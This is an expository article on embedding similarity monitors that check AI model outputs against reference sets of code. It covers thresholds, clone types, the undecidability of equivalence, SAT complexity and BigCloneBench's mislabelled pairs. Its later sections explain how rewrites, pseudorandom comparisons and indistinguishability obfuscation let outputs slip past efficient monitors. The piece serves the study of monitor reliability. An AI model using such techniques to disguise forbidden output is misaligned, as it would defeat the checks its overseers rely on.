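# Can embedding similarity monitors detect functionally equivalent but rewritten model outputs?

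## Embedding monitors, rewritten programs and functional equivalence

An embedding similarity monitor is software that compares each new output of an AI model with a stored collection of known items, called the reference set, and raises an alarm when the output is close enough to one of them. The reference set might contain licensed source code, functions with known security flaws, or programs that the model must not produce. A neural network first turns each text into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The monitor then treats the embeddings as vectors and measures how similar their directions are.

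An exact copy of a stored item gets the same embedding, so it is easy to catch. An output is harder to catch when a person or the AI model has renamed, reordered or restructured parts of it but it still does the same job. Programs are useful for studying this problem because "does the same job" can be defined exactly for a program, and because software engineers have been looking for disguised copies of code since the early 1990s.

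### How the monitor works

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, describe an embedding model as a function from texts to points in a space of many dimensions. Training adjusts the network so that related inputs land near each other and unrelated inputs land far apart. A monitor built on such a model works in four steps:

1. The owner runs every item in the reference set through the embedding model and stores the resulting vectors.
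2. When the AI model produces an output, the monitor embeds it with the same network.
3. The monitor computes the cosine similarity between the new vector and each stored one, and keeps the highest value.
4. If that value reaches a threshold chosen in advance, the monitor raises an alarm and names the item that matched.

For two vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths:

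cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a stored item has the vector (1, 2, 2) and a new output has (2, 1, 2). The products of their matching entries add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and each vector has length 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Another output, with the vector (2, −2, 1), has a cosine of 0 with the stored item because 2 − 4 + 2 = 0. A monitor with a threshold of 0.85 flags only the first output, and one with a threshold of 0.90 flags neither.

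A monitor's results therefore depend heavily on its threshold, and the right threshold depends on the embedding model. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common models on the same 1,379 sentence pairs. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another, although all six ranked the pairs about equally well. The acceptance rates differed because each model's scores fall within its own narrow band. For code, *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) likewise sets a separate threshold for each model.

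Many deployed systems nonetheless use one fixed similarity threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found nine such checks in the code of agent software, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, ships a filter that treats two documents as duplicates at a similarity of 0.95. These checks are attractive because comparing vectors takes little compute, whereas asking a large language model to read every output beside every stored item is slow and expensive.

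The design is older than modern neural networks. *The Development of a Software Clone Detector* (Davey, Barson and colleagues, mid-1990s) described a tool for telephone-exchange software that turned each procedure into 296 numbers: 100 for the pattern of indentation, 100 for line lengths and 96 for how often each keyword occurred. The user set a minimum cosine, and the tool listed every procedure above it. Engineers chose these features by hand, whereas an embedding model learns its features in training, and nobody can tell in advance by inspecting them which changes to a program will move its vector.

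### One function in seven versions

The following Python function adds up the even numbers in a list. Sun and colleagues use a C++ function with the same purpose to illustrate a rewrite.

```python
def sum_even(nums):
    total = 0
    count = len(nums)
    for i in range(count):
        if nums[i] % 2 == 0:
            total += nums[i]
    return total
```

The table lists this original and six changed versions, with the result of each on the list [3, 4, 7, 10].

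| Version | What changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Nothing | 14 |
| Renamed | `sum_even`, `nums`, `total`, `count` and `i` become `f`, `a`, `s`, `n` and `k` | 14 |
| Statements reordered | `count = len(nums)` moves above `total = 0` | 14 |
| Loop restructured | `i = 0` comes before the loop, `while i < count:` replaces the `for` line, and `i += 1` ends the loop body | 14 |
| Unused code added | A new line, `spare = count * 3`, that nothing reads | 14 |
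| Different algorithm | The body becomes `return sum(nums) - sum(x for x in nums if x % 2)` | 14 |
| Odd-number near-copy | `== 0` becomes `== 1` | 10 |

The near-copy is still named `sum_even` and differs from the original by one character, but it adds up the odd numbers. A monitor that is meant to detect what a program does should flag the other five rewrites but not this one. The different algorithm gets the same result as the original by adding up the whole list and subtracting the odd numbers, though its body shares almost no text with the original.

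### Three meanings of "the same"

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same result on every input. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition for rewrites. On any input, both programs must return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same effects on the outside world, and either both halt or both run forever. Whether two programs are equivalent can depend on which inputs are permitted. On lists of whole numbers, the different algorithm always agrees with the original. But on the list [2, 0.3], the original returns 2 and the different algorithm returns 1.9999999999999998, because the computer rounds at each step.

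Functional similarity is looser than equivalence and covers programs that perform the same task by some agreed standard, such as solving the same programming-contest problem. A function that summed the even numbers in a list but rejected empty lists would be similar to `sum_even` without being equivalent to it.

Textual similarity concerns only how programs are written, so two programs can look alike but behave differently, or look different but behave the same. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (Sohail and Ali, 2025) orders kinds of program equivalence from strictest to loosest. Identical text guarantees an identical syntax tree (the compiler's outline of a program's structure), which guarantees identical compiled instructions, which guarantee identical function. None of these guarantees holds in reverse. Renaming variables changes only the text, while adding the same numbers in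 a different order changes the text, syntax tree and instructions but not the function.

Which of these a monitor's owner should want depends on what is in the reference set.

For licensed code, a monitor should mostly measure textual and structural similarity. In *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), the Court of Justice of the EU held that copyright in a computer program does not extend to its functionality, so an alarm on every program that does the same thing would flag a lot of lawful work. A dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text, shows how much a program's text can change while its function stays nearly the same. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, rewrote the library with the AI model Claude to drop its old licence. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the release note, which calls the new version a "drop-in replacement", and reports that the library's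 original author denied there was any right to relicense it. Blanchard's *chardet rewrite controversy* reports near-zero overlap between the old and new code on three similarity measures. It also discloses that Claude had chardet in its training data and that its subagents read old source files in three sessions. No similarity score would reveal that history. The two versions are also not strictly equivalent, since the release note advertises better accuracy, which means different answers on some inputs.

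Detecting known vulnerable code requires a narrower test of equivalence, which is whether two programs behave alike on the inputs that trigger the flaw, even if they differ elsewhere. The repaired version of a function is usually a near-copy of the vulnerable one. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compared vulnerable functions with benign counterparts using CodeBERT, a neural network trained on source code, and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.9988. Any threshold low enough to catch a lightly edited copy of the flaw would therefore also flag most of the fixes.

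Functional similarity is the natural target when monitoring for a forbidden item, such as a program that carries out a particular attack. A version with different file names or a faster algorithm is just as unwelcome, even if its results differ slightly.

### The four types of code clone

Software engineers call a pair of similar code fragments a code clone, and they sort clones into four types. Roy and Cordy, in *Benchmarks for Software Clone Detection*, give the usual wording, which runs roughly as follows:

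- **Type 1:** identical code apart from white space, layout and comments.
- **Type 2:** identical structure, but with different names, literal values or data types as well.
- **Type 3:** a copy with statements changed, added or removed.
- **Type 4:** fragments that perform the same computation through different syntax. These are also known as semantic clones.

The scheme comes from the same telephone-software project as the 296-number vectors. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) traces it to a 1993 workshop paper by Carter, Frank and Tansley. The three also issued a technical report, *Clone detection in telecommunications software systems* (1994). The early definitions differ from the modern ones. In the version that Davey and colleagues printed, a Type 4 clone was code that did the same thing as an existing piece of code, and its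 author may not have known that the existing piece was there. The two texts did not have to look different. Davey and colleagues built their tool to handle only the first three types and left Type 4 for later.

Researchers still disagree about how to define Type 4 clones. The 1993 definition requires identical function, and a widely cited 2009 definition by Roy and colleagues requires "the same computation", which no program can decide in general. But Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, accept "the same or similar functionality" and call Types 3 and 4 "fuzzy". They leave open whether bubble sort and merge sort, two different ways to sort a list, count as clones. The choice of definition affects any published detection rate, because a detector that finds 90% of loosely similar pairs may do much better or worse on strictly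 equivalent ones.

In the running example, the renamed version is a Type 2 clone of the original and the version with unused code is Type 3. The reordered and restructured versions are borderline between Type 3 and Type 4. Svajlenko and Roy mention both reordering and changing a `for` loop into a `while` loop under Type 4, but in such a short function most of the text stays the same, which suggests Type 3. The different algorithm is clearly Type 4. The odd-number near-copy is a Type 2 clone because it differs only in a literal value. By clone type, the one version with the wrong function is therefore closer to the original than four of the five with the right one. The types grade how far the text has changed, so a low type number doesn't guarantee that two programs behave alike.

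### Kinds of rewrite

A behaviour-preserving rewrite changes a program's text but not its results. Researchers testing detectors apply such rewrites mechanically so they know in advance which pairs should match. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) assembled 51 of them in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*. Four reorder existing parts, 12 add or remove parts that have no effect, and 35 replace one construction with another, as in renaming and loop conversion. Sun and colleagues use five broader families, one of which moves code into or out of helper functions. Xu and colleagues exclude new algorithms, so their tests cover at most four of the five equivalent rewrites in the table.

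Even a simple rewrite can change what a program does. Xu and colleagues give the example of the `continue` statement, which skips to the next round of a loop. A `for` loop advances its counter automatically, but the restructured version of `sum_even` relies on the line `i += 1`. If it used `continue` to skip odd numbers, it would skip that line too and loop forever at the first odd number. Researchers therefore check their rewrites with tests. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of 14 rewrites throughout three Python projects with almost 43,000 tests between them, and every test had the same outcome as before. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the programs are equivalent. For example, the original `sum_even` and the near-copy that sums odd numbers both return 4 for the list [1, 3, 4], so a test suite with only that list would pass the wrong program.

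Some test sets also include edits that change behaviour. *SCRBench* (2026), a collection of program pairs, uses five edits that preserve behaviour, including renaming and inserting an unused assignment, and four that change it. One of these four flips comparisons, for instance from "equal" to "not equal", which would make `sum_even` add up the odd numbers instead. Without pairs whose behaviour differs, a detector that labelled every pair a match would get a perfect score.

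### Measuring a monitor's errors

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 really match something in the reference set. The counts below are invented.

| | True match | Not a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 80 | 40 |
| No alarm | 20 | 860 |

Recall is the share of true matches that the monitor catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of non-matches that raise an alarm, here 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 73% here. Precision and F1 depend on how common true matches are. With 9,000 non-matches instead of 900 and the same false positive rate, the monitor would raise 400 false alarms, and precision would drop to 17%.

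All four numbers are calculated at a single threshold. AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, covers every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true match scores higher than a randomly chosen non-match, so 100% means perfect ranking and 50% is no better than guessing. Suppose the renamed version of `sum_even` scores 0.95 against the original, the restructured loop 0.90 and the different algorithm 0.70, while the odd-number near-copy scores 0.98 and an unrelated function 0.40. Each of the three true matches scores higher than the unrelated function but lower than the near-copy, so the true match ranks higher in three of the six comparisons and the AUC is 50%.

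Removing the near-copy from that test raises the AUC to 100%, while removing the unrelated function instead lowers it to zero. The AUC therefore depends as much on the chosen non-matches as on the monitor. Frias found the same problem with written instructions. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" reversed the meaning but left the cosine at 0.9608. When the test set paired lightly edited reversals with reworded instructions that kept the meaning, the AUC was exactly zero in 13 of 18 combinations of embedding set-up and task. When the overlap in wording was balanced between the two groups, the same set-ups scored between 44% and 81.5%.

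## What computability and complexity theory rule out

A better embedding model or threshold can remove some of a monitor's errors, but no design can remove all of them. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property that depends only on the function a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. Every such property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program's text and always answer correctly whether the program has it. "Gives the same result as the stored item on every input" is such a property, so *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano et al., 2025) calls semantic clone detection undecidable.

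### Proof that no algorithm decides equivalence

The proof needs only one item in the reference set, a function that ignores its input and returns 0. It starts from the problem of deciding whether a program M ever stops when run on an input x. This is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work.

Suppose a program H could correctly decide, for every program M and input x, whether M halts on x. Then we could write a program D that takes a program's text and runs H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H returns yes and halts if H returns no. So when D is given its own text, it halts exactly when H returns that it doesn't. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

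Now take any M and x and write this function:

```python
def probe(n):
    run(M, x)    # may never finish
    return 0
```

Here `run` executes M on x, discards whatever M prints or returns, and counts a crash as halting. `probe` returns 0 for every n if M halts on x and never returns if M runs forever, so it is equivalent to the stored function exactly when M halts on x. An algorithm that decided equivalence to `return 0` would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

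The argument doesn't depend on the stored function being trivial. It also works for `sum_even` if the body of `sum_even` replaces the last line of `probe`.

Most useful programs do stop, so a monitor's owner might hope to avoid the problem by considering only programs that always halt. That doesn't work either:

```python
def clock(n):
    return 1 if halts_within(M, x, n) else 0
```

This function runs M on x for at most n steps and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. It always halts, and it is equivalent to `return 0` exactly when M never halts on x. Deciding equivalence among programs that always halt would therefore solve the halting problem too.

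### Why a monitor has infinitely many errors

An embedding monitor is a program that always stops with either an alarm or no alarm. If it were right about every possible text, it would decide functional equivalence, which no program can do in general, so it must err on some texts. The same is true of a trained detector, an LLM judge, or any combination of them that always ends in a yes or a no.

The monitor also errs on infinitely many outputs. If it erred on only finitely many, a table could list those outputs with the correct answers, and the monitor could check the table first. The patched monitor would never err, which is impossible. The proof only requires that the patched monitor exist, so it doesn't matter that nobody would know which outputs to put in the table.

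One of the errors occurs on a program that contains a full copy of the monitor and runs it on the program's own text, with `return 0` as the stored item. (A standard trick lets a program reproduce its own text.) The program returns 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, so it differs from `return 0` when the monitor flags it and matches `return 0` when the monitor doesn't. A monitor is unlikely to encounter such a program by accident, because the program has to include all the weights of the neural network, which can take up hundreds of megabytes, while `sum_even` takes up less than 200 bytes.

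A counting argument also shows that an embedding monitor must report a match for some functions that behave differently. An embedding of 768 numbers with 32 bits each can take at most 2^24,576 values, or about 10^7,398. The series `return 0`, `return 1`, `return 2` and so on contains infinitely many different functions, so at least two of them share a vector. Their cosine is 1, so the monitor reports a match at every threshold. Using exact real numbers would not help much. In 768 dimensions, at most about 10^567 directions can have pairwise cosines below 0.9, so an infinite list of different functions must still contain pairs with a cosine of at least 0.9.

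The counting argument is weaker than Rice's theorem when the reference set is fixed. With one stored item, the monitor only has to separate matches from non-matches, and two vectors would be enough for that. The argument shows only that no single embedding can work for every possible reference set. The numbers involved are also so large that this limit matters little in practice. A 256-bit file fingerprint has far fewer possible values than an embedding, and engineers routinely use such fingerprints to tell files apart.

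### What the theorem leaves open

These theoretical results don't give an error rate on typical outputs. A monitor can have infinitely many possible errors and still make them rarely, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but they make up only 0.1% of the first million whole numbers. Only measurements on realistic programs can show whether a monitor misses one rewrite in a thousand or nine in ten.

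The theorem also does not determine which kind of error a monitor makes. A monitor that flags only identical text raises no false alarms but misses every rewrite, and one that flags everything misses none. A checker that may also answer "don't know" can be right every time it gives a definite answer, and practical equivalence checkers use this option.

Whether matching is decidable also depends on how a match is defined. If two programs match when both solve a contest problem on all valid inputs, Rice's theorem still applies, because that is a property of the functions they compute. But if they only have to pass a fixed list of tests within a time limit, the question can be decided by running the tests.

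Many individual rewrites are easy to undo. To undo renaming, a tool can replace the names in each function with `v1`, `v2`, `v3` and so on in order of first appearance, leaving built-in names such as `len` alone. The original `sum_even` and its renamed version then become the same text, so they get the same embedding. Sohail and Ali count renamed programs as having the same syntax tree even without this step, but that is not quite right in Python, where the tree stores the names. The table gives a possible way to undo each rewrite of `sum_even`.

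| Rewrite | Step that undoes it | Where the step runs into trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renamed | Number the names in order of first appearance | Other code may refer to the old names |
| Statements reordered | Put independent statements in a fixed order | The tool must know what each statement reads and changes |
| Loop restructured | Turn every counting `for` loop into a `while` loop | `continue` and changes to the counter need special care |
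| Unused code added | Delete assignments that nothing reads | No tool can find every line that has no effect |
| Different algorithm | No general step | Finding one for all programs would decide equivalence |

Sohail and Ali point out that undoing a change in the order of operations requires knowing which operations give the same result in any grouping, and that this depends on the data. Grouping doesn't affect the result for whole numbers, but it can for decimals because of rounding, as with `sum_even` on the list [2, 0.3]. A tool that did not account for this would merge programs that are not strictly equivalent.

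Testing can prove that two programs differ, but not that they are equivalent. A single input that gives different results is enough, as the list [3, 4, 7, 10] does for `sum_even` and its odd-number near-copy. If both programs always halt, trying every input in turn will eventually find a difference if there is one, but will never end if there is none. Even when a difference exists, it may appear only on very large inputs. If M takes a trillion steps to halt, `clock` matches `return 0` on every input below a trillion. If either program might not halt, even a single test can be inconclusive, because a program that is still running may still finish.

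### Restricted programs

Equivalence is decidable for programs that are limited enough. One such class is the finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that read their input one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. Many simple text filters work this way. An algorithm can compare two automata by listing every pair of states they can reach together on the same input. If one automaton accepts and the other rejects in any of these pairs, they differ, and otherwise they are equivalent. Two automata with 10 and 20 states have at most 200 such pairs, so the check takes a fraction of a second.

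Equivalence can also be decided when the range of inputs is finite and both programs halt on all of them. Sohail and Ali note that comparing every output is then enough. But the time this takes grows quickly with the size of the input. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, which take roughly four seconds to check at a billion tests per second. At the same rate, checking a function of two 32-bit numbers takes about 585 years. For `sum_even` on lists of ten 32-bit numbers, there are around 10^96 inputs.

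Halting and equivalence are decidable in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine that returns to an earlier state without new input will repeat itself forever, so an observer can tell whether it halts by waiting until it either stops or repeats a state. This method is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, and the observer might have to wait through all of them.

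Code without loops or recursion that works on fixed-width numbers is a more useful case. Differences between two such programs can be subtle. For example, `(x + y) / 2` and `x + (y - x) / 2` both compute a midpoint and always agree in ordinary arithmetic with division rounding down, but they can disagree in 8-bit arithmetic, where results wrap around at 256. For x = 100 and y = 200, the sum 300 wraps around to 44, so the first version returns 22, while the second returns 150.

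An equivalence checker can find such an input by turning the question into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true:

1. Write each program as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that work on single bits.
2. Feed the same input bits to both circuits. The midpoint example has 16.
3. Add gates that output 1 if the two results differ in any bit.
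4. Give each gate a variable of its own, and write short clauses that link the variable to the gate's inputs.
5. Require the final output to be 1.

The resulting formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the programs disagree, and any solution contains such an input. Each clause needs at most three variables, so the formula is an instance of 3-SAT, the standard version of the satisfiability problem.

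The conversion also works in reverse. For any formula with n variables, we can write a loop-free program that reads n bits and returns 1 if they make the formula true and 0 otherwise. This program is equivalent to `return 0` exactly when the formula has no solution, so checking equivalence is at least as hard as showing that a formula has no solution.

Complexity theorists call such a problem coNP-complete. P is the class of yes/no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class where every "no" has one. For equivalence, an input on which the programs differ proves a "no". If P and NP are different, as most theorists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm solves any coNP-complete problem.

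Embedding monitors run in polynomial time, since the work in a standard transformer grows roughly with the square of the text's length. If P ≠ NP, such a monitor must misjudge whether some loop-free programs are equivalent, even though their equivalence is decidable. It must make infinitely many of these errors, because a lookup table could correct any finite number.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

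Until October 2026, many results on hard problems rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case on formulas with n variables. Checking whether a loop-free program with n input bits is equivalent to `return 0` would then also take time exponential in n for some programs.

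On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation that one of its AI models had found. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed k, the algorithm decides k-SAT, in which each clause has up to k variables, and even counts the solutions. For n variables and m clauses, its running time is

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

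The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, which contradicts both ETH and its strong version, which says that the best possible running time for k-SAT approaches 2^n as k grows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes ETH with a deterministic algorithm that also counts solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of that result on 16 October with no human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

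The gain grows extremely slowly with the number of variables. If the hidden constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent equals n for 65,536 variables and falls to n/2 only at 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits. The real algorithm is slower still. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that it performs a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

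Other problems benefit only if they convert to k-SAT without adding many variables. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem because the conversion adds too many. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds the same obstacle in graph problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural encoding needs about n log n variables, and at that size the new running time is no longer subexponential in n.

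Equivalence checking often has this problem too, because the formula needs a variable for every gate as well as every input bit. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 4,096 AND gates before any addition, but the input has only 128 bits. Trying all 2^128 inputs is infeasible, and an algorithm whose exponent grows with the number of variables, here several thousand, is no improvement.

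The refutation therefore removes one reason for believing that loop-free equivalence takes exponential time, but it doesn't make the problem easy. A weaker assumption can replace the refuted one for many purposes. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this statement, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε.

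Rice's theorem is unaffected, since it holds even for algorithms with unlimited time. The argument about polynomial-time monitors is also unaffected, because it depends on P ≠ NP, not on ETH. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he believed P ≠ NP but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

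He also pointed out that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the problems people care about. Practical solvers mostly use conflict-driven clause learning, which tries values for the variables and, after each contradiction, adds a clause ruling out the combination that caused it. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the ETH-refuting algorithm will ever beat this method.

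### Programs disguised on purpose

The hard cases so far are worst cases, and a monitor may never meet them. Cryptography provides hard cases that anyone can produce on demand. It relies on pseudorandom generators, which Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao introduced in 1982. Such a generator G might stretch a secret 128-bit string into 256 bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. Consider this function, where y is a fixed 256-bit string and the input x has 128 bits:

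```python
def hidden(x):
    return 1 if G(x) == y else 0
```

If the author computed y from a secret string, the function returns 1 on that string and 0 on everything else. If the author picked y at random, there is almost certainly no such string, and the function is equivalent to `return 0`. An efficient monitor that scored the two kinds of program noticeably differently could tell G's output from random bits, which contradicts the definition of G. So any efficient monitor has an AUC of almost exactly 50% at distinguishing them. Running the programs on test inputs is no better, because only one input in 2^128 reveals the difference.

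A human reader can still see that `hidden` makes a suspicious comparison, which program obfuscation aims to conceal. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can rewrite every program so that its text reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was obfuscated. Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built a version whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied.

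If those assumptions hold, no efficient monitor can tell from the text whether obfuscated code came from a licensed function or from an independently written, equivalent function of the same length. Nor can it distinguish an obfuscated `hidden` from an obfuscated `return 0` of the same size, so it cannot detect that `hidden` contains a comparison.

The 2021 construction is far too slow for ordinary software. Its guarantee applies only when comparing obfuscated programs with each other. Obfuscated code looks nothing like normal code, so a monitor could raise an alarm whenever it appears.

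## What clone detection benchmarks measure

Computability theory gives no error rate for ordinary programs, so researchers estimate one with benchmarks. A clone detection benchmark is a collection of program pairs, each labeled as a clone or a non-clone. Many detectors reach an F1 above 90% on the most popular benchmarks, even for semantic clones. These scores are weak evidence that disguised copies are fairly easy to catch, because most of the semantic clone labels in the best-known benchmark are wrong by the usual definition, and the usual tests let detectors train on the same tasks they are tested on.

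Most of these scores belong to trained detectors, which learn from labelled pairs to decide whether two programs are clones. An embedding monitor more often uses a frozen embedding from a general model not trained for this task. The labels matter for both, because choosing an embedding model or threshold by its benchmark score carries any faults in the benchmark into the monitor.

### How BigCloneBench gets its pairs

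BigCloneBench is the standard collection for Java. Jeffrey Svajlenko, Chanchal Roy and colleagues introduced it in 2014 to measure how many clones a detection tool finds. It draws on 2.5 million Java files from about 25,000 open-source projects, and its fullest version has 8,915,130 clone pairs and 288,367 non-clone pairs. Nobody could compare that many pairs by hand. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe how the builders produced them:

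1. They chose 43 common functions, such as copying a file, and wrote a short specification and at least one example implementation for each. There are 101 examples in all.
2. They searched the Java files for keywords and code patterns typical of each function. This gave 77,933 candidate methods (Java's name for functions inside a program).
3. Human judges looked at one candidate at a time and decided whether it performed the function. For 88% of the candidates, only one judge did so.
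4. Software then formed the pairs. Any two accepted methods or examples for the same function became a clone pair. Each example and each rejected method became a non-clone pair.
5. Software also sorted the clone pairs into types according to how much text they shared.

The function "Copy File" shows how quickly the pairs multiply. Its specification is "copies a file", and the search terms matched any method containing both "read" and "write". The search found 37,102 candidates. The judges accepted 3,084 and rejected 34,018. With the 6 examples, that makes 3,090 accepted pieces of code and 3,090 × 3,089 / 2 = 4,772,505 clone pairs, more than half of the benchmark. There are only 6 × 34,018 = 204,108 non-clone pairs.

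The judges' instructions allowed a method to do other things as well, related or not. The shortest Copy File example is three lines long and calls a library function. One accepted method is 762 lines long and copies a file at some point. Another prints a configuration file to the screen, and a third uploads a file to a server. Under the pairing rule, all of these are clones of each other.

To assign clone types, the software first removed differences in layout, names and literal values. If two methods were still not identical, it measured the share of lines or tokens each had in common with the other and took the smaller share. Pairs below 50% were labeled Weak Type 3/Type 4, a category that holds 8,498,894 pairs, or 95% of the total. Pairs are in this category because their texts differ, and no one has checked that the two methods in each pair do the same job, but researchers commonly treat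 them as the benchmark's semantic clones.

### Checking the labels by hand

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul drew a random sample of 406 pairs from this category, with at least one pair for each function. For every pair, each of them judged separately whether the two methods had the same main functionality. They concluded that 27 pairs were genuine clones and 379 were mislabelled, an error rate of 93%. They had disagreed about 42 pairs before discussing them, but even if all 42 were genuine, 84% of the labels would still be wrong.

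The two researchers also gave the 406 pairs to the language model GPT-4o, which agreed with them on 394. They reconsidered the other 12 and accepted the model's answer on two. In one of these, GPT-4o had found a logical error in a palindrome test that both researchers had missed. Their earlier paper, *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning* (2022), reported a lower error rate of 86%, based on a sample of 100 Copy File pairs.

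Pairing methods compounds the errors in their individual labels. Of the 211 Copy File pairs in the newer sample, only 10 (4.7%) were genuine. If 22% of the accepted methods mainly copy files, the chance that two random ones both do is 0.22 × 0.22, or just under 5%, which is close to the observed rate.

Whether BigCloneBench's labels are wrong depends on the definition of a clone. Kitsios and colleagues point out that the benchmark uses a looser definition, which counts two methods as clones if both perform the chosen function, whatever else they do. That definition would suit a monitor that looks for a stored function inside a longer output, and the 762-line method does contain a match for the three-line example. But only 18,519 of the 4.77 million Copy File pairs include an example. Nearly all the others pair two methods from unrelated projects that each copy a file. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul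 found no paper that used the labels in the looser sense.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench as a dataset. In 139 of them, the results depended on the Weak Type 3/Type 4 labels, and all 139 reported a recall or F1 above 80%. One paper reported a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 88.3%. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul calculate that if 93.3% of the clone labels are wrong, the true precision is 6.7% and the true recall 5.9%. The precision figure is reasonable if wrong labels are as common among the detector's alarms as elsewhere. The recall figure does not follow, because removing mislabelled pairs should reduce the total number of clones as well as the number found. The true recall could be high or low, and it cannot be determined from the published figure.

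The benchmark remains valid for its original purpose of testing tools on Types 1 to 3, because those types require only similar text, which the software measured directly. Traditional text-comparison tools usually get very low recall scores on the weak category. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul think these tools are probably better than their scores suggest, since most of the pairs counted as missed were not clones.

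BigCloneBench also has too few non-clone pairs to train on. Some researchers have made more by pairing methods for different functions and assuming that they don't match. But at least 77 of the methods accepted for "Copy Directory" call a method named `copyFile`, so by the benchmark's rule they would match the "Copy File" methods. CodeXGLUE, a popular collection of tests for code models, includes an altered copy of BigCloneBench with more than twice as many non-clone pairs as its source version. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul could not establish how its makers had generated the extra pairs.

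### Detecting clones from names alone

If the labels are mostly wrong, a detector needs some other way to predict them so well. *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found that the names used in the code provide one. It listed the 20 most frequent names in the code for each functionality and measured the overlap between functionalities, from 0 for no shared names to 1 for identical lists. The average overlap in BigCloneBench was 0.038. Methods that copy files contain many names like `FileInputStream`, while methods that log in to a server contain `FTPClient` and `login`. The keyword search in the second step of building the benchmark would tend to produce this pattern.

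To find out how far names alone could take a detector, Yu and colleagues built a deliberately bad one. It works as follows:

1. It lists the distinct names in a method, plus the kinds of statement that occur, and ignores their order and number.
2. It turns each entry into a vector and multiplies that vector by one learned matrix.
3. It keeps the largest value in each position across all entries, which leaves a single vector of 100 numbers for the method.
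4. It reports a clone if the cosine similarity of two such vectors reaches a threshold.

This is an embedding monitor with about the simplest network possible. It can detect that a method contains a loop and the name `close`, but not whether `close` comes inside the loop or after it. It still reached an F1 of 93% on BigCloneBench, compared with 93% to 96% for three deep neural networks that process the structure of the code.

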